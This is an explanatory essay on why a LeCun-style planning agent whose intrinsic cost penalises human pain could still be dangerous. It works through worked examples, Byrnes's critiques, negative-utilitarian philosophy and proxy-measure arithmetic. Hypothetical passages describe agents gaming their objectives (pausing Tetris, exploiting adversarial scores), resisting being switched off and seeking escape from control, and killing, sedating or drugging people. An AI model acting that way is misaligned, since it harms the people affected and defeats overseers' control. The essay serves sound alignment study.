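# Why an AI That Treats Human Pain as a Cost Could Still Be Dangerous: Misspecified Objectives and Instrumental Convergence in Planning Agents

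## What is an intrinsic cost, and how does a planning agent use it?

An intrinsic cost is a fixed function, written by an agent's designers, that takes a description of a situation and returns one number for how bad that situation is for the agent. A planning agent predicts the results of possible actions and picks the sequence with the lowest predicted cost. Control engineers have planned with predictive models since the 1950s, mostly using uncontroversial costs such as the distance between a robot arm and its target. The cost is harder to agree on when an agent is supposed to work among people and do many different jobs, because it must then take some account of those people.

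Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, described such an agent in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He suggested including human pain in the agent's cost, so that the agent would find human pain unpleasant. Critics reply that a capable agent with such a cost could still be dangerous. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, start by learning to imitate human text. LeCun's agent would instead learn how the world works largely by observing it, and the cost would guide its actions.

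### One decision, step by step

LeCun divides the agent into modules. Perception turns sensor signals into an estimate of the current state of the world. The world model predicts the results of actions. The cost module scores states. It consists of the intrinsic cost and a critic, which is trained to estimate how much intrinsic cost a plan will lead to later. The actor proposes actions and sends the chosen ones to the motors. A short-term memory stores past states and their costs, and a "configurator" adjusts the other modules to the current task.

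Perception supplies the current state, s[0], and the actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T−1]. The world model predicts the state after each action in turn. The cost module scores the predicted states and adds up the scores, and the actor changes the sequence to lower the total. Prediction, scoring and revision repeat until the actor settles on a low-cost plan. The agent then carries out the first action, or the first few, observes the world again and makes a new plan.

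In symbols, the agent looks for the actions that achieve

$$\min_{a[0],\ldots,a[T-1]} \; \left( \sum_{t=1}^{T} IC(s[t]) \; + \; TC(s[T]) \right)$$

where each s[t+1] is the world model's prediction from s[t] and a[t], IC is the intrinsic cost, and TC (for "trainable cost") is the critic. LeCun's own formula adds the critic's output at every predicted state. Counting it once, at the last state, is the usual form in control engineering and avoids charging the plan twice for the same stretch of future.

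Suppose a household robot has an intrinsic cost with two terms, hunger and human pain. Hunger runs from 0 with a full battery to 10 with an empty one. Human pain also runs from 0 to 10, and a program computes it by scoring faces in the camera image. Hunger has a weight of 1 and human pain a weight of 2. A box has just fallen on someone's hand. Pain is now 4 and hunger is 6, and the robot plans two steps ahead.

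| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Critic's estimate of what follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the charger, then charge | 6 + 2×4 = 14 | 3 + 2×4 = 11 | 10 | 35 |
| Lift the box, then drive to the charger | 7 + 2×1 = 9 | 8 + 2×0 = 8 | 5 | 22 |
| Lift the box, then stand still | 7 + 2×1 = 9 | 7 + 2×0 = 7 | 15 | 31 |

The robot lifts the box. Over the two planned steps alone, standing still after the rescue would have the lowest cost (16 against 17), since driving drains the battery. The critic reverses that order because, in past experience, a robot that stood still with a low battery soon ran out of power.

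Setting the weight on human pain to 0 changes the robot's choice. Suppose that, of the critic's 10 points for the first plan, 8 are for the expected pain of the person still under the box and 2 are for hunger. Driving straight to the charger then costs 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 and lifting the box first costs 7 + 8 + 5 = 20, so the robot drives past the trapped hand. The switch comes at a weight of about 0.8. The robot's world model still predicts the same consequences, including the pain, but the predicted pain no longer affects the total.

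The critic learns from a memory that stores each past state with its time and intrinsic cost. Training adjusts the critic to predict, from an old state, the intrinsic cost that came later. The simplest version minimizes the squared difference between the prediction and that later cost, but LeCun also allows for more elaborate versions that predict a discounted total of future costs. In both cases, the critic only estimates what the fixed function will return, and its estimates may be wrong in situations unlike any in the memory.

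Planning this way is slow, and the agent has only one world model to plan with. LeCun therefore adds a faster mode, in which a trained policy produces an action directly from the perceived state. The policy learns by copying the results of earlier planning, so the intrinsic cost also shapes the actions the agent takes without planning.

### What LeCun puts in the cost

LeCun gives two reasons for writing a cost instead of programming the behaviour directly. Designing an objective is less work than designing a complete behaviour, and it is more robust, because an agent with an objective can look for another way to meet it when conditions change, whereas a fixed rule may fail. This adaptability is much of the design's appeal, but it is also the source of the safety dispute, since the agent may find a way that the designers would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

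Two short passages describe what the intrinsic cost contains. One, in the overview of the modules, lists states that might feel "good", meaning that they score low. These include standing up (for a legged robot), influencing the world, interacting with people, having a full energy supply, encountering a new situation (to motivate curiosity), fulfilling a particular program, and "perceiving joy in nearby humans to motivate empathy". Painful situations, easily recognisable dangers such as fire, and wielding dangerous tools would score high.

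Six pages later, LeCun explains what pain and hunger could mean for a robot: overloads from outside forces, hazardous electrical, chemical or thermal surroundings, excessive power consumption, and low energy reserves. He adds that social drives might lead the agent to seek human company, find interaction with people and their praise rewarding, and find "their pain unpleasant (akin to empathy in social animals)". He says nothing more about human pain, including how to detect it, how to score it, or how to weigh it against the other drives.

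A weight there must be, because the drives add up. Each one is a separate submodule, and the intrinsic cost is their weighted sum:

$$IC(s) = u_1 IC_1(s) + u_2 IC_2(s) + \cdots + u_k IC_k(s)$$

The configurator sets the weights u and can shift them from task to task. A person's pain and the robot's battery charge therefore trade against each other at some rate, as in the example of the fallen box.

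LeCun says the submodules themselves must be immutable, meaning that neither learning nor outside modification can change them. This is meant to prevent "a kind of behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He does not spell out the mechanism, but the obvious one is that a system which works to lower its cost could minimize it by rewriting the function that computes it. The cost would then be zero even though the battery was still flat and the hand was still under the box. He is also wary of letting the configurator do anything complicated to the intrinsic cost, because the basic drives, including any terms that serve as safety guardrails, might become hard to control.

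Immutability preserves the function the designers wrote, even if it is the wrong one. Taken literally, the ban on outside modification would also stop the designers from correcting a mistake in a running agent.

This discussion takes up little of the paper. The text runs to 48 pages before the references, and about twenty of them cover the design and training of the world model, which LeCun considers the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades. He calls the work a position paper, and much else in it is also a sketch. But he lists what is missing from the proposal, and the list does not include what to write in the intrinsic cost. It covers whether the world model can learn from video, how the actor should search for plans, how the memory should work and how the configurator should find subgoals. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022),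 a summary the company published four months earlier, also omits the content of the intrinsic cost from its open points, though it mentions one more possible ingredient, a penalty for breaking hard-coded behavioural constraints.

Working systems have not filled the gap. Researchers have built planners on the type of world model that LeCun favours, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts abstract features of a scene instead of every pixel. But their cost is much simpler than a set of drives. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes the standard method, in which the agent minimises the distance between its predicted state and a goal state in the model's internal representation. That may be enough for putting a cup on a shelf, but it does not test a cost on human pain, because people's pain is not part of the calculation unless the goal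 state includes it.

### Cost, reward and two kinds of misalignment

Most research on machine objectives uses rewards, while LeCun uses costs, which he describes as negative rewards. A robot that incurs a cost of 5 for hitting a wall receives a reward of −5, so minimising the total cost maximises the total reward. A later architecture paper, *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026), defines the general problem of learning through action as maximising an expected sum of rewards in which later ones count for less. Findings about badly chosen reward functions are therefore directly relevant to intrinsic costs.

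LeCun's agent differs from most reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error, in where its cost comes from. In most reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, and the agent has no access to the function that computes it. The agent may have to roll into a fire to discover that fire is bad. LeCun's agent contains the function, so it can simulate rolling into the fire in its world model, compute the cost and stay away. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, point out that, unlike in reinforcement learning, the agent need not act in reality to predict a future cost. Learning should therefore take fewer real-world trials and be less hazardous. But someone still has to supply the function, and Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that learning through action depends on well-specified reward functions, which are rarely available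 in natural settings.

Designers who cannot write down what they want usually write down a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The household robot's face score is a proxy for pain. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) holds that some gap between a proxy and the goal is inevitable because a measured objective may correlate with the developer's true goal but cannot capture it fully. The worry about planning agents applies whenever a good planner can find such a gap and score better by using it, even if gaps are not inevitable.

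Outer misalignment occurs when the cost function itself scores unwanted outcomes as good. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), Steven Byrnes describes a program that learned to survive forever at Tetris by pausing the game. If the objective is to avoid losing, pausing fully satisfies it, so the fault lay in the objective.

Inner misalignment is a different fault, in which the trained agent pursues a goal that differs from the cost function used to train it. For example, in the video game CoinRun, the player dodges enemies and obstacles to collect a coin, which normally sits at the far right end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers trained an agent on this version and then moved the coin to the middle. The agent ran to the end of the level and typically ignored the coin. The objective had always been to collect the coin, but during training the coin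 was always at the end of the level, and the agent had learned to head there.

More varied training fixed the problem. An agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later collect them wherever they appeared. This is encouraging, though the researchers knew in advance which two things they had to separate. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a reason to take such failures more seriously than plain incompetence. The agent keeps its skills in out-of-distribution situations, meaning ones unlike its training examples, and can use them to bring about arbitrarily bad states.

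The terms outer and inner alignment come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which applied them to a neural network that learns during training to run its own search, guided by an objective that nobody wrote. Byrnes adapted the terms to agents with a built-in reward function and a learned critic, and warns readers that both usages are in circulation. His version is more useful for LeCun's agent. Outer alignment then depends on whether the intrinsic cost scores states as the designers would wish, and inner alignment depends on whether the critic's estimates match the intrinsic cost that a plan will bring. Designers cannot secure the critic by making it immutable, because it has to change to learn.

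Byrnes, who works full-time on this problem, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost module to make a capable agent kind or controllable. He thinks an agent built on the few hints in LeCun's paper would probably be indifferent to human welfare and, through instrumental convergence, motivated to escape human control. He later restated the problem in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, writing that the source code of such an agent will have a slot for the reward function and programmers can put whatever they want in it, but no one knows what that should be.

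## What would a capable planner do if its cost were human pain?

The simplest cost based on human pain is the sum of everyone's pain over the period the agent plans for. We assume that the agent measures pain perfectly, in every person and in every future it predicts, although real measurements have their own errors. We also assume that its world model is accurate and that it can carry out any plan it chooses. If the result is still bad, the cause is the choice of objective.

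In a simple example, 1,000 people each suffer 10 units of pain a year, and an agent plans 50 years ahead. No one is born in that time, and no one dies unless the agent kills them. The agent has four plans. It can do nothing, or it can develop a medicine that removes 40% of everyone's pain from year 6. It can also sedate everyone permanently after year 1, which leaves each person with 0.1 units of pain a year, or kill everyone painlessly after year 1.

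| Plan | Calculation | Total pain |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 × 10 × 50 | 500,000 |
| Medicine | 1,000 × 10 × 5 + 1,000 × 6 × 45 | 320,000 |
| Sedation | 1,000 × 10 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.1 × 49 | 14,900 |
| Painless killing | 1,000 × 10 × 1 | 10,000 |

The agent kills everyone. The medicine, presumably what the designers had in mind, costs more than twenty times as much as sedation, and a better medicine would hardly help. One that ended all pain from year 6 would still cost 50,000, because people would suffer while the agent worked on it. Even a perfect cure ready at the end of year 1 would only tie with killing, and any pain afterwards would make killing the lower-cost plan.

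Suppose the designers add a penalty for each death. Killing then has a cost of 10,000 units plus 1,000 times the penalty. If the penalty is above 4.9 units, which is less than half a year of one person's ordinary pain, the agent sedates people instead of killing them. Raising it further, even to a million, changes nothing, since nobody dies under sedation. The designers can also penalize sedation. With penalties of about 6.3 units for each person-year of unconsciousness and more than 310 for each death, the medicine has the lowest cost of the four plans.

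That doesn't settle the matter, because a capable planner looks for plans beyond these four. It might find an operation that leaves people alive and awake but unable to feel much.

### Average pain, caused pain, and pain minus pleasure

Perhaps total pain is the wrong quantity. Designers could use average pain, count only the pain that the agent causes, or subtract pleasure from pain. To compare these, we assume that ordinary life contains 12 units of pleasure per person per year and sedation contains none. We also add a fifth plan, in which the agent keeps everyone on a drug drip from year 2 that produces 100 units of pleasure a year and leaves 0.1 units of pain. Carrying out the plans hurts no one.

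| Plan | Average pain, summed over 50 years | Pain caused by the agent | Total pain minus pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 500 | 0 | −100,000 |
| Medicine | 320 | 0 | −280,000 |
| Sedation | 14.9 | 0 | 2,900 |
| Painless killing | undefined after year 1 | 0 | −2,000 |
| Drug drips | 14.9 | 0 | −4,897,100 |

Average pain is undefined in an empty world, because the calculation divides zero by zero, so a programmer must decide what the code returns. If it returns 0, killing everyone is again the highest-scoring plan, with a score of 10. If the code requires at least one living person, the highest-scoring plan is to keep alive only the person who feels the least pain. If one of the 1,000 feels nothing under sedation, the agent can sedate that person, kill the other 999 and still score 10. Adding 9,000 people who feel no pain would also lower the average from 10 to 1, even though the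 original 1,000 would suffer as much as before.

Counting only the pain that the agent causes is the least alarming of these wordings, because an agent with nothing else to gain can do nothing. But it gives the agent no reason to help anyone. The household robot did not drop the box, so it could leave the hand underneath, and if lifting the box would hurt for a moment, this wording implies that it should leave it there. The wording also allows painless killing, which scores 0 like the other plans, so any other drive in the cost, such as hunger, would decide between them. The designers might therefore give the agent credit for pain it prevents. But pain caused minus pain prevented is total pain measured from a different starting point. The medicine scores −180,000, sedation −485,100 and killing −490,000, which is the same order as before.

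Subtracting pleasure from the cost makes the medicine the best of the original four plans and makes killing people worse than leaving them alone. But this ranking depends on how good ordinary life is. With 5 units of pleasure a year instead of 12, killing would again beat the medicine, with a cost of 5,000 compared to 70,000. In either case, the drug drips score far better than every other plan.

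### People on drug drips

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes tried to turn LeCun's few phrases about social drives into something a programmer could build. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate it from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans are experiencing joy, whether the robot is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether a human is in pain. Engineers combine the scores, with pain lowering the total, then train a neural network to predict the result and freeze that network inside the intrinsic cost.

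Byrnes then imagines an AI that straps people into beds on endless morphine and heroin drips, until they are so delirious that they keep thanking it for leaving the drip on. The scene scores 10 out of 10 for interaction, joy, company and praise, and 0 out of 10 for pain. LeCun's wider mix of drives discourages killing, because dead people give no praise, but it doesn't discourage the drips. The ratings need not be mistaken for this to happen, because the scene does extremely well on the five questions.

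Byrnes does not claim that the AI would certainly buy heroin, and he points out that he isn't trying to get heroin himself, although it would presumably feel very good. If nothing like the heroin drips has ever happened, the critic may give them no special value. But LeCun's planner can score futures it has only imagined, so if the whole plan fits within its planning horizon, it can find the plan's low score without having tried any of it.

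Byrnes (2026) has since made a more general claim in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. The paper describes a "Sympathy Reward", which is positive when an agent thinks that someone it regards as a friend feels pleasure and negative when it thinks the friend feels displeasure. This is close to the pain-minus-pleasure column. Byrnes expects such a drive, by itself, to produce an agent that ruthlessly maximises bliss, either with heroin drips or by killing everyone and filling the universe with "hedonium".

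Hedonium is matter arranged to generate as much pleasant experience as possible. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how an AI whose final goal is pleasure might make hedonium by running digital minds in a state of euphoria, without any mental faculties that pleasure does not need. If the agent's cost function includes such minds, even putting humans on drips is not optimal, because human bodies produce pleasure inefficiently. If it includes only humans, the agent has a reason to make more humans and put them on drips too.

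Byrnes concedes that this is not the worst possible future, but he objects that people who want to keep living normal lives should be able to, and he thinks the vast majority would agree. He argues that in humans, a second drive concerned with other people's approval holds sympathy in check, though whether a programmer could copy that arrangement is a separate question.

### Why patches run out

Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation, in which an AI satisfies its goal as written but violates its programmers' intentions. John Danaher's commentary on the book, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes a series of attempted fixes. The programmers tell an AI to make people smile, and it paralyses their facial muscles into a permanent grin. They forbid it to interfere directly with the muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls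 them. They then tell it to make people happy instead, and it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

The same thing happens with pain, because a planner ranks plans, and penalising the top one doesn't change the scores of the others. The planner will choose the intended plan, the medicine, only if the designers have penalised every plan that would otherwise score better, including those nobody has thought of, by enough to rank it below the medicine.

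The next rival plan is also likely to resemble the last. Killing scored well because it lowered pain by ending people's lives, which the cost did not include. Sedation keeps people alive but takes away nearly everything else about living. The operation that numbs people also keeps them awake, but takes away most of what they would want to be awake for. Each repair protects one specific thing, and the planner then finds the lowest-cost plan that spares it.

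Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted by IEET, thinks human values are fragile in just this way. He argues that getting a goal 90% right doesn't give you 90% of the value, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of a phone number doesn't reach somebody 90% similar to the person you wanted. That is probably too strong as a general rule. An agent minimizing pain minus pleasure still chose the medicine from the first four plans, even though its objective leaves out freedom, friendship and truth. An omission does no harm as long as no available plan scores better because of it. But a more capable agent has more plans available, and one of those, the drips, did score better because of what the objective left out.

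Another possible repair is to have the agent bring total pain below 350,000 and then stop, rather than minimize it. The medicine, sedation and killing all meet that target equally well. According to IEET, Bostrom also worries that an agent can never be quite certain it has reached its target, so it may keep acting to remove any remaining doubt. Programmers could let it stop at 95% confidence, but it might still get there in a way no human would have chosen. Danaher admits to not knowing what to make of this, since it is hard to say how far-fetched a possibility must be before we can ignore it.

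Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, raises a more basic objection to the concept, which is that "intention" is too vague to define it. People use AI because it finds solutions they had not thought of. When AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game astonished everybody, including its creators. They had not intended that move, yet nobody would call it perverse. Wolf-Brenner adds that some of Bostrom's examples are just vague instructions, and that it is unfair to blame a sandwich-maker for using ham when no one mentioned that the customer was a vegetarian.

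The complaint about the definition is fair, but what matters for safety is whether the designers would reject the plan if they saw it in advance. They would clearly reject universal sedation, but not AlphaGo's move. Wolf-Brenner's point about novelty still makes the designers' job harder. If they excluded every plan they had not anticipated, they would also exclude unanticipated medicines, which the agent was built to find. It also matters little to the sedated people whether the machine or its instructions were at fault.

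### The argument in moral philosophy

Philosophers debated whether to minimize suffering decades before anyone proposed it as an objective for machines. Karl Popper saw no moral symmetry between suffering and happiness. In a passage reproduced in *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, he writes that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is already doing well. He proposed replacing the greatest happiness of the greatest number with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". Popper meant this as a modest aim for public policy. He feared that the pursuit of happiness would serve as an excuse for benevolent dictatorship, and he wanted governments to fight avoidable misery and leave happiness mainly to private initiative.

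Taken as the whole of morality, the principle becomes negative utilitarianism, the view that our only duty is to minimise suffering. R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, replied with a ruler who controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. The ruler would therefore have a duty to use it, though Smart thinks we should certainly call the act wicked. Even a painful killing, such as a stab in the back, would usually reduce suffering, because most people would otherwise suffer more from toothache and illness.

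Smart noticed that Popper could defend himself by appealing to two other principles he had set beside the one on suffering, roughly "tolerate the tolerant" and "no tyranny". A ruler who blows up the world might well break both. Smart answers that these principles get much of their force from the misery that tyranny causes in the long run, and there is no long run after the explosion. Even if they have force apart from that misery, they conflict with the duty to reduce suffering, and someone who took that duty seriously would override them. The designers' penalty for each death has the same weakness, because in a weighted sum a large enough amount of pain can always outweigh it.

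Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, traces the objection to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it before Smart, in 1955, against his own view that no amount of good can make up for some evils. Knutsson defends negative utilitarianism without denying that it can make killing everyone right. He argues that ordinary utilitarianism, which adds up well-being and subtracts suffering, has the same problem. Under that theory, it would be right to kill all of us and replace us with genetically modified beings, brains in vats or sentient machines if their total well-being were slightly higher. Even in a paradise without any suffering, it would be right to kill the inhabitants to make room for happier ones.

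Knutsson thinks that killing to prevent harm is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots somebody who is about to murder a bystander. Killing to create extra happiness seems to him harder to excuse. Readers who think that happy lives have value in themselves will probably disagree, and he openly traces the disagreement to his belief that no experience is ever better than neutral. Someone designing a cost doesn't need to settle this, because both formulas can recommend getting rid of everyone, and adding pleasure changes what the agent replaces us with.

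Weaker forms of negative utilitarianism give pleasure some weight but give pain more. In the example, counting every unit of pain double ranks killing (8,000) ahead of the medicine (40,000) again, with the drips still far ahead of both. To avoid a duty to end all sentient life, Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) bases value on needs instead of pleasure and pain. Whether negative utilitarianism faces worse objections than ordinary utilitarianism is also still disputed. Johan Gustafsson accepts that many common objections apply to both theories, but in 2022 he offered new ones that he thought applied only to the negative kind. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* maintains that ordinary utilitarianism faces counterparts to these objections, and worse ones.

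Defenders also reply that, in practice, killing everyone would rarely be the best way to reduce suffering. Knutsson gives several reasons. If only humans died, there would be room for more wild animals, many of whom suffer, and no one left to help them. Beings that suffer could evolve again. If humans survived, they might reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe. An advanced AI released to cause extinction might spread through space and create vast numbers of new sentient beings. There are also reasons to cooperate with people who hold different values. Knutsson grants that there are considerations on the other side too, and does not try to decide which are stronger.

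Most of these reasons would not apply to the planner with the 1,000 people, because its cost includes only human pain. Any harm that extinction might do to wild animals, aliens or new kinds of digital mind would not add to that cost. Caring about all suffering therefore gives a negative utilitarian more reason to avoid causing extinction than this planner's objective provides.

### A kind machine that opposes births

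In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger reached a similar conclusion from a very different starting point. He imagines a superintelligence that fully respects human interests and understands our values better than we do. It finds that conscious creatures on Earth suffer more than they can admit to themselves, because evolution gave them an "existence bias", a drive to keep living even when suffering outweighs happiness. It also finds that they fundamentally care more about avoiding suffering than about gaining happiness. Since no one can suffer from not existing, it concludes that it would be kindest if no more such creatures came into existence.

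The scenario is not a prediction, and in Metzinger's account it is not a case of misalignment. It also doesn't involve killing. Anti-natalists hold that people should stop having children, and *Introduction: Better never to kill?* reports that most of them abhor the idea of ending existing lives to stop suffering, including David Benatar, the best known. Metzinger also allows that the machine's factual premise could be false, or that the machine could make it false by changing our brains so that our lives became worth living.

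A planner can reach the same policy without a philosophical argument. In a 100-year version of the example, 1,000 children replace the first generation after year 50. The designers have ruled out killing, sedation and drips, and the medicine keeps working. Total pain is then 620,000. If the agent prevents the births, the total falls to 320,000, and the penalty for deaths does not apply because nobody has died early.

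Lukas Gloor, who thinks that reducing suffering is extremely important, doubts that Metzinger's machine would simply discover its conclusion. In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, he argues that there is no single correct way to teach a machine ethics, so even a wise and benevolent machine's conclusions would reflect its creators' choices. They have to decide what "ethics" means, or which examples the machine learns from and how to label them. A machine that inferred our values from our actual choices could never conclude that our wish to go on living is a bias. One that worked out what better-informed versions of ourselves would want might conclude this, depending on how its creators told it to resolve our inconsistencies. Gloor thinks the creators should aim for a future that people with very different values could support, which most probably rules out an end to all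 births.

### From a theory's implication to a machine's behaviour

Smart's ruler is an objection to negative utilitarianism, which is a claim about which acts are right, and shouldn't be read as a forecast about machines. People who accept the theory also have affections, habits, doubts and a fear of prison, and most of them have never tried to hurt anybody. If they realize that the theory requires destroying the world, they can take that as a reason to give it up, as Smart wanted his readers to do.

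A planner of LeCun's type has no corresponding step, so the thought experiment fits it better than it fits any philosopher. The planner ranks plans by their cost, and a plan that would appal its designers can still have a low one. It may well be able to predict their reaction, but the prediction does not change the ranking unless that reaction affects the cost.

In other respects Smart's example fits worse. Smart could simply stipulate that his ruler had the weapon, but a machine has to find a plan, predict its results and carry it out. The household robot looks only two steps ahead, so it would never consider universal sedation. It might also be using its fast policy, which repeats what has worked before. And a real attempt could fail. Suppose that a failed attempt to kill everyone leaves people with their ordinary pain and no medicine, at a cost of 500,000. Killing then has a lower expected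 cost than the medicine only if its chance of success is above about 37%. Below that, an agent choosing between the two would work on the medicine.

The same cost can make an agent a devoted medical researcher or a mass killer, depending on what the agent is able to do. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from Bostrom's book, gives a similar example of an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time the AI can only do that by being useful, so it answers questions helpfully, shows a delightful personality and makes money, and the sponsor grows more satisfied as it improves. Then it becomes capable enough to make the sponsor happy by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

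## Can a measure of human pain be trusted once a planner optimises it?

The planner that chose between killing and sedating a thousand people had a perfect measure of their pain. A real machine would have to use a proxy, because no sensor detects pain itself. It could score faces or voices, ask people how they feel, or run a model trained on labelled examples. All of these can fail in ordinary situations, since some people smile through a migraine, actors scream without being hurt, and unconscious patients report nothing. *Pain as the fifth vital sign* describes self-report as subjective and lists underreporting among its problems.

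A nurse can work with a pain measure that is usually right, but the measure becomes less reliable when a planner optimises it. The planner looks for the plans with the best scores, and a plan can score well either because it spares people pain or because the measure understates their pain.

### From labelled video to a frozen scorer

*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the source of the drug-drip example, also gives the most detailed account of how a pain measure might get into an intrinsic cost. Byrnes guesses that engineers would build LeCun's social drives by paying workers to rate video from early tests, in which the robot may only be flailing at random. The engineers would then train a network on those ratings and freeze it inside the cost.

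From then on, the planner relies on a network's prediction of how the workers would have labelled a picture. This measure can be wrong because the workers misjudged the pain or because the network mispredicts their labels. More careful labelling can reduce the first kind of error. Byrnes is mainly concerned with the second, which he divides into two problems of generalising from known examples to new ones.

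One problem is that the frozen scorer, whose examples show a clumsy robot among ordinary people, will later have to score scenes unlike any of them. Byrnes imagines an AI whose scorer responds to films of happy people as if the people were in the room. The AI starts making its own films and finds that certain changes to the texture of the image produce extremely good scores. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. The film itself is harmless, but the AI would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

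The other problem is that the critic has to estimate the later cost of plans unlike anything in its memory. The household robot's critic might have learned that little pain follows when a room is quiet. It could then give a low estimate to a plan that shuts a crying child in a soundproof room. The frozen scorer might rate the child's face correctly, but the planner would use it only for the few steps that the world model predicts. Byrnes expects this problem to be severe for an AI that can invent new technology, since many of its possible plans would have no precedent.

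Both problems get worse because the agent searches through possible actions. Suppose a scorer badly underestimates pain in one scene out of a million. A robot that came across 1,000 scenes a day by chance would meet such a scene about once every three years. A planner that compares a million imagined scenes before acting will meet one per decision on average, and the underestimate makes the planner more likely to choose it. The search can therefore have the same effect as an adversary who designs inputs to fool a network, even though there is no hostile intent.

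In the comments on the essay, a reader suggested first training the network on huge amounts of video of human body language. Byrnes replied that engineers would do something like this anyway, since it is standard practice, and that the unsolved problem lies elsewhere. Better training should still make large errors rarer, so a planner would have to search harder to find one, though how much that helps is partly an empirical question.

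### Scoring the agent's internal state

Another reader objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost is computed from a state representing the scene, not from camera images. This state is a list of numbers that perception produces or the world model predicts. The objection is a fair reading of LeCun's paper, and it makes the film example less of a problem, since a good representation should distinguish a person in the room from a person on a screen.

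Byrnes conceded that the scorer's problem might shrink but saw no reason for it to disappear, and the critic's problem would remain. Labelling might also become much harder, because the numbers in the agent's state depend on how it represents a scene as well as on what is in the scene. If someone is physically comfortable but distressed, the right label may depend on which of those facts the state represents, and a human rater cannot tell which by looking at the numbers.

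He also raised a problem that LeCun's paper does not resolve. The world model keeps learning, so its internal numbers can change their meaning, while the scorer that takes them as input must stay fixed. Suppose one number is high whenever a nearby person grimaces. After another month of learning, the world model may use that number for the brightness of the room and represent grimaces elsewhere. The frozen scorer would then score a bright room as severe pain. Engineers could retrain the scorer after every such change, but they would need new labels, and the intrinsic cost would no longer be immutable.

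Roman Leventov replied that immutability is a matter of degree. The world model could learn so slowly that the cost, the critic and people's understanding of the system all keep pace with it, and its higher-level concepts might hardly change over five years. That would make the design consistent, but an agent that can barely form new concepts would lack much of what LeCun wants from a machine that learns by observation.

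In a longer reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Leventov (2023) suggested giving the AI data from brain implants so that it could detect unhappiness more directly. The AI might then notice the pain of someone smiling through a migraine. But a model would still have to learn which neural activity indicates unhappiness, and a planner could look for ways to change the signal without helping the person. Leventov thought that access to people's mental states might be more dangerous than useful. He also proposed adding parts to the critic to check whether plans follow sound ethics, psychology and science. Byrnes replied that he would have no idea what code to write for this, even if only one person's opinion of those subjects counted.

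### The arithmetic of a noisy score

How much optimisation damages a measure depends on what the measure's errors look like. In the simplest case, a noisy measure remains useful however hard a planner optimises it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is therefore too strong as a slogan: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Let V be a plan's true value, here the amount of pain it spares people compared with an average plan. The planner sees only a score S = V + E, where E is an error. If V and E are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected true value of a plan with score s is

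$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S=s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

When a plan's true value and the measurement error have equal spread, on average half of a high score is real and half is error. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1, so the score S has a standard deviation of about 1.41. The best of a million draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 4.86 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring plan therefore has an average score of about 6.9 and an average true value of about 3.4.

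| Plans compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value with an error-free score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 1 billion | 8.6 | 4.3 | 6.1 |

Searching through more plans still finds better ones, though they are worth less than they score. Even if the errors have three times the spread of the true values, the highest-scoring of a million plans is worth about 1.5, although it scores 15.4.

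Errors with a heavy tail are far more harmful. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as the value grows. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x², for any x above 1. The largest of a million errors is typically more than 1,000, while the true values rarely exceed 5, so the planner in effect picks the plan with the largest error. That plan's true value averages about 0.003, compared with 3.4 before.

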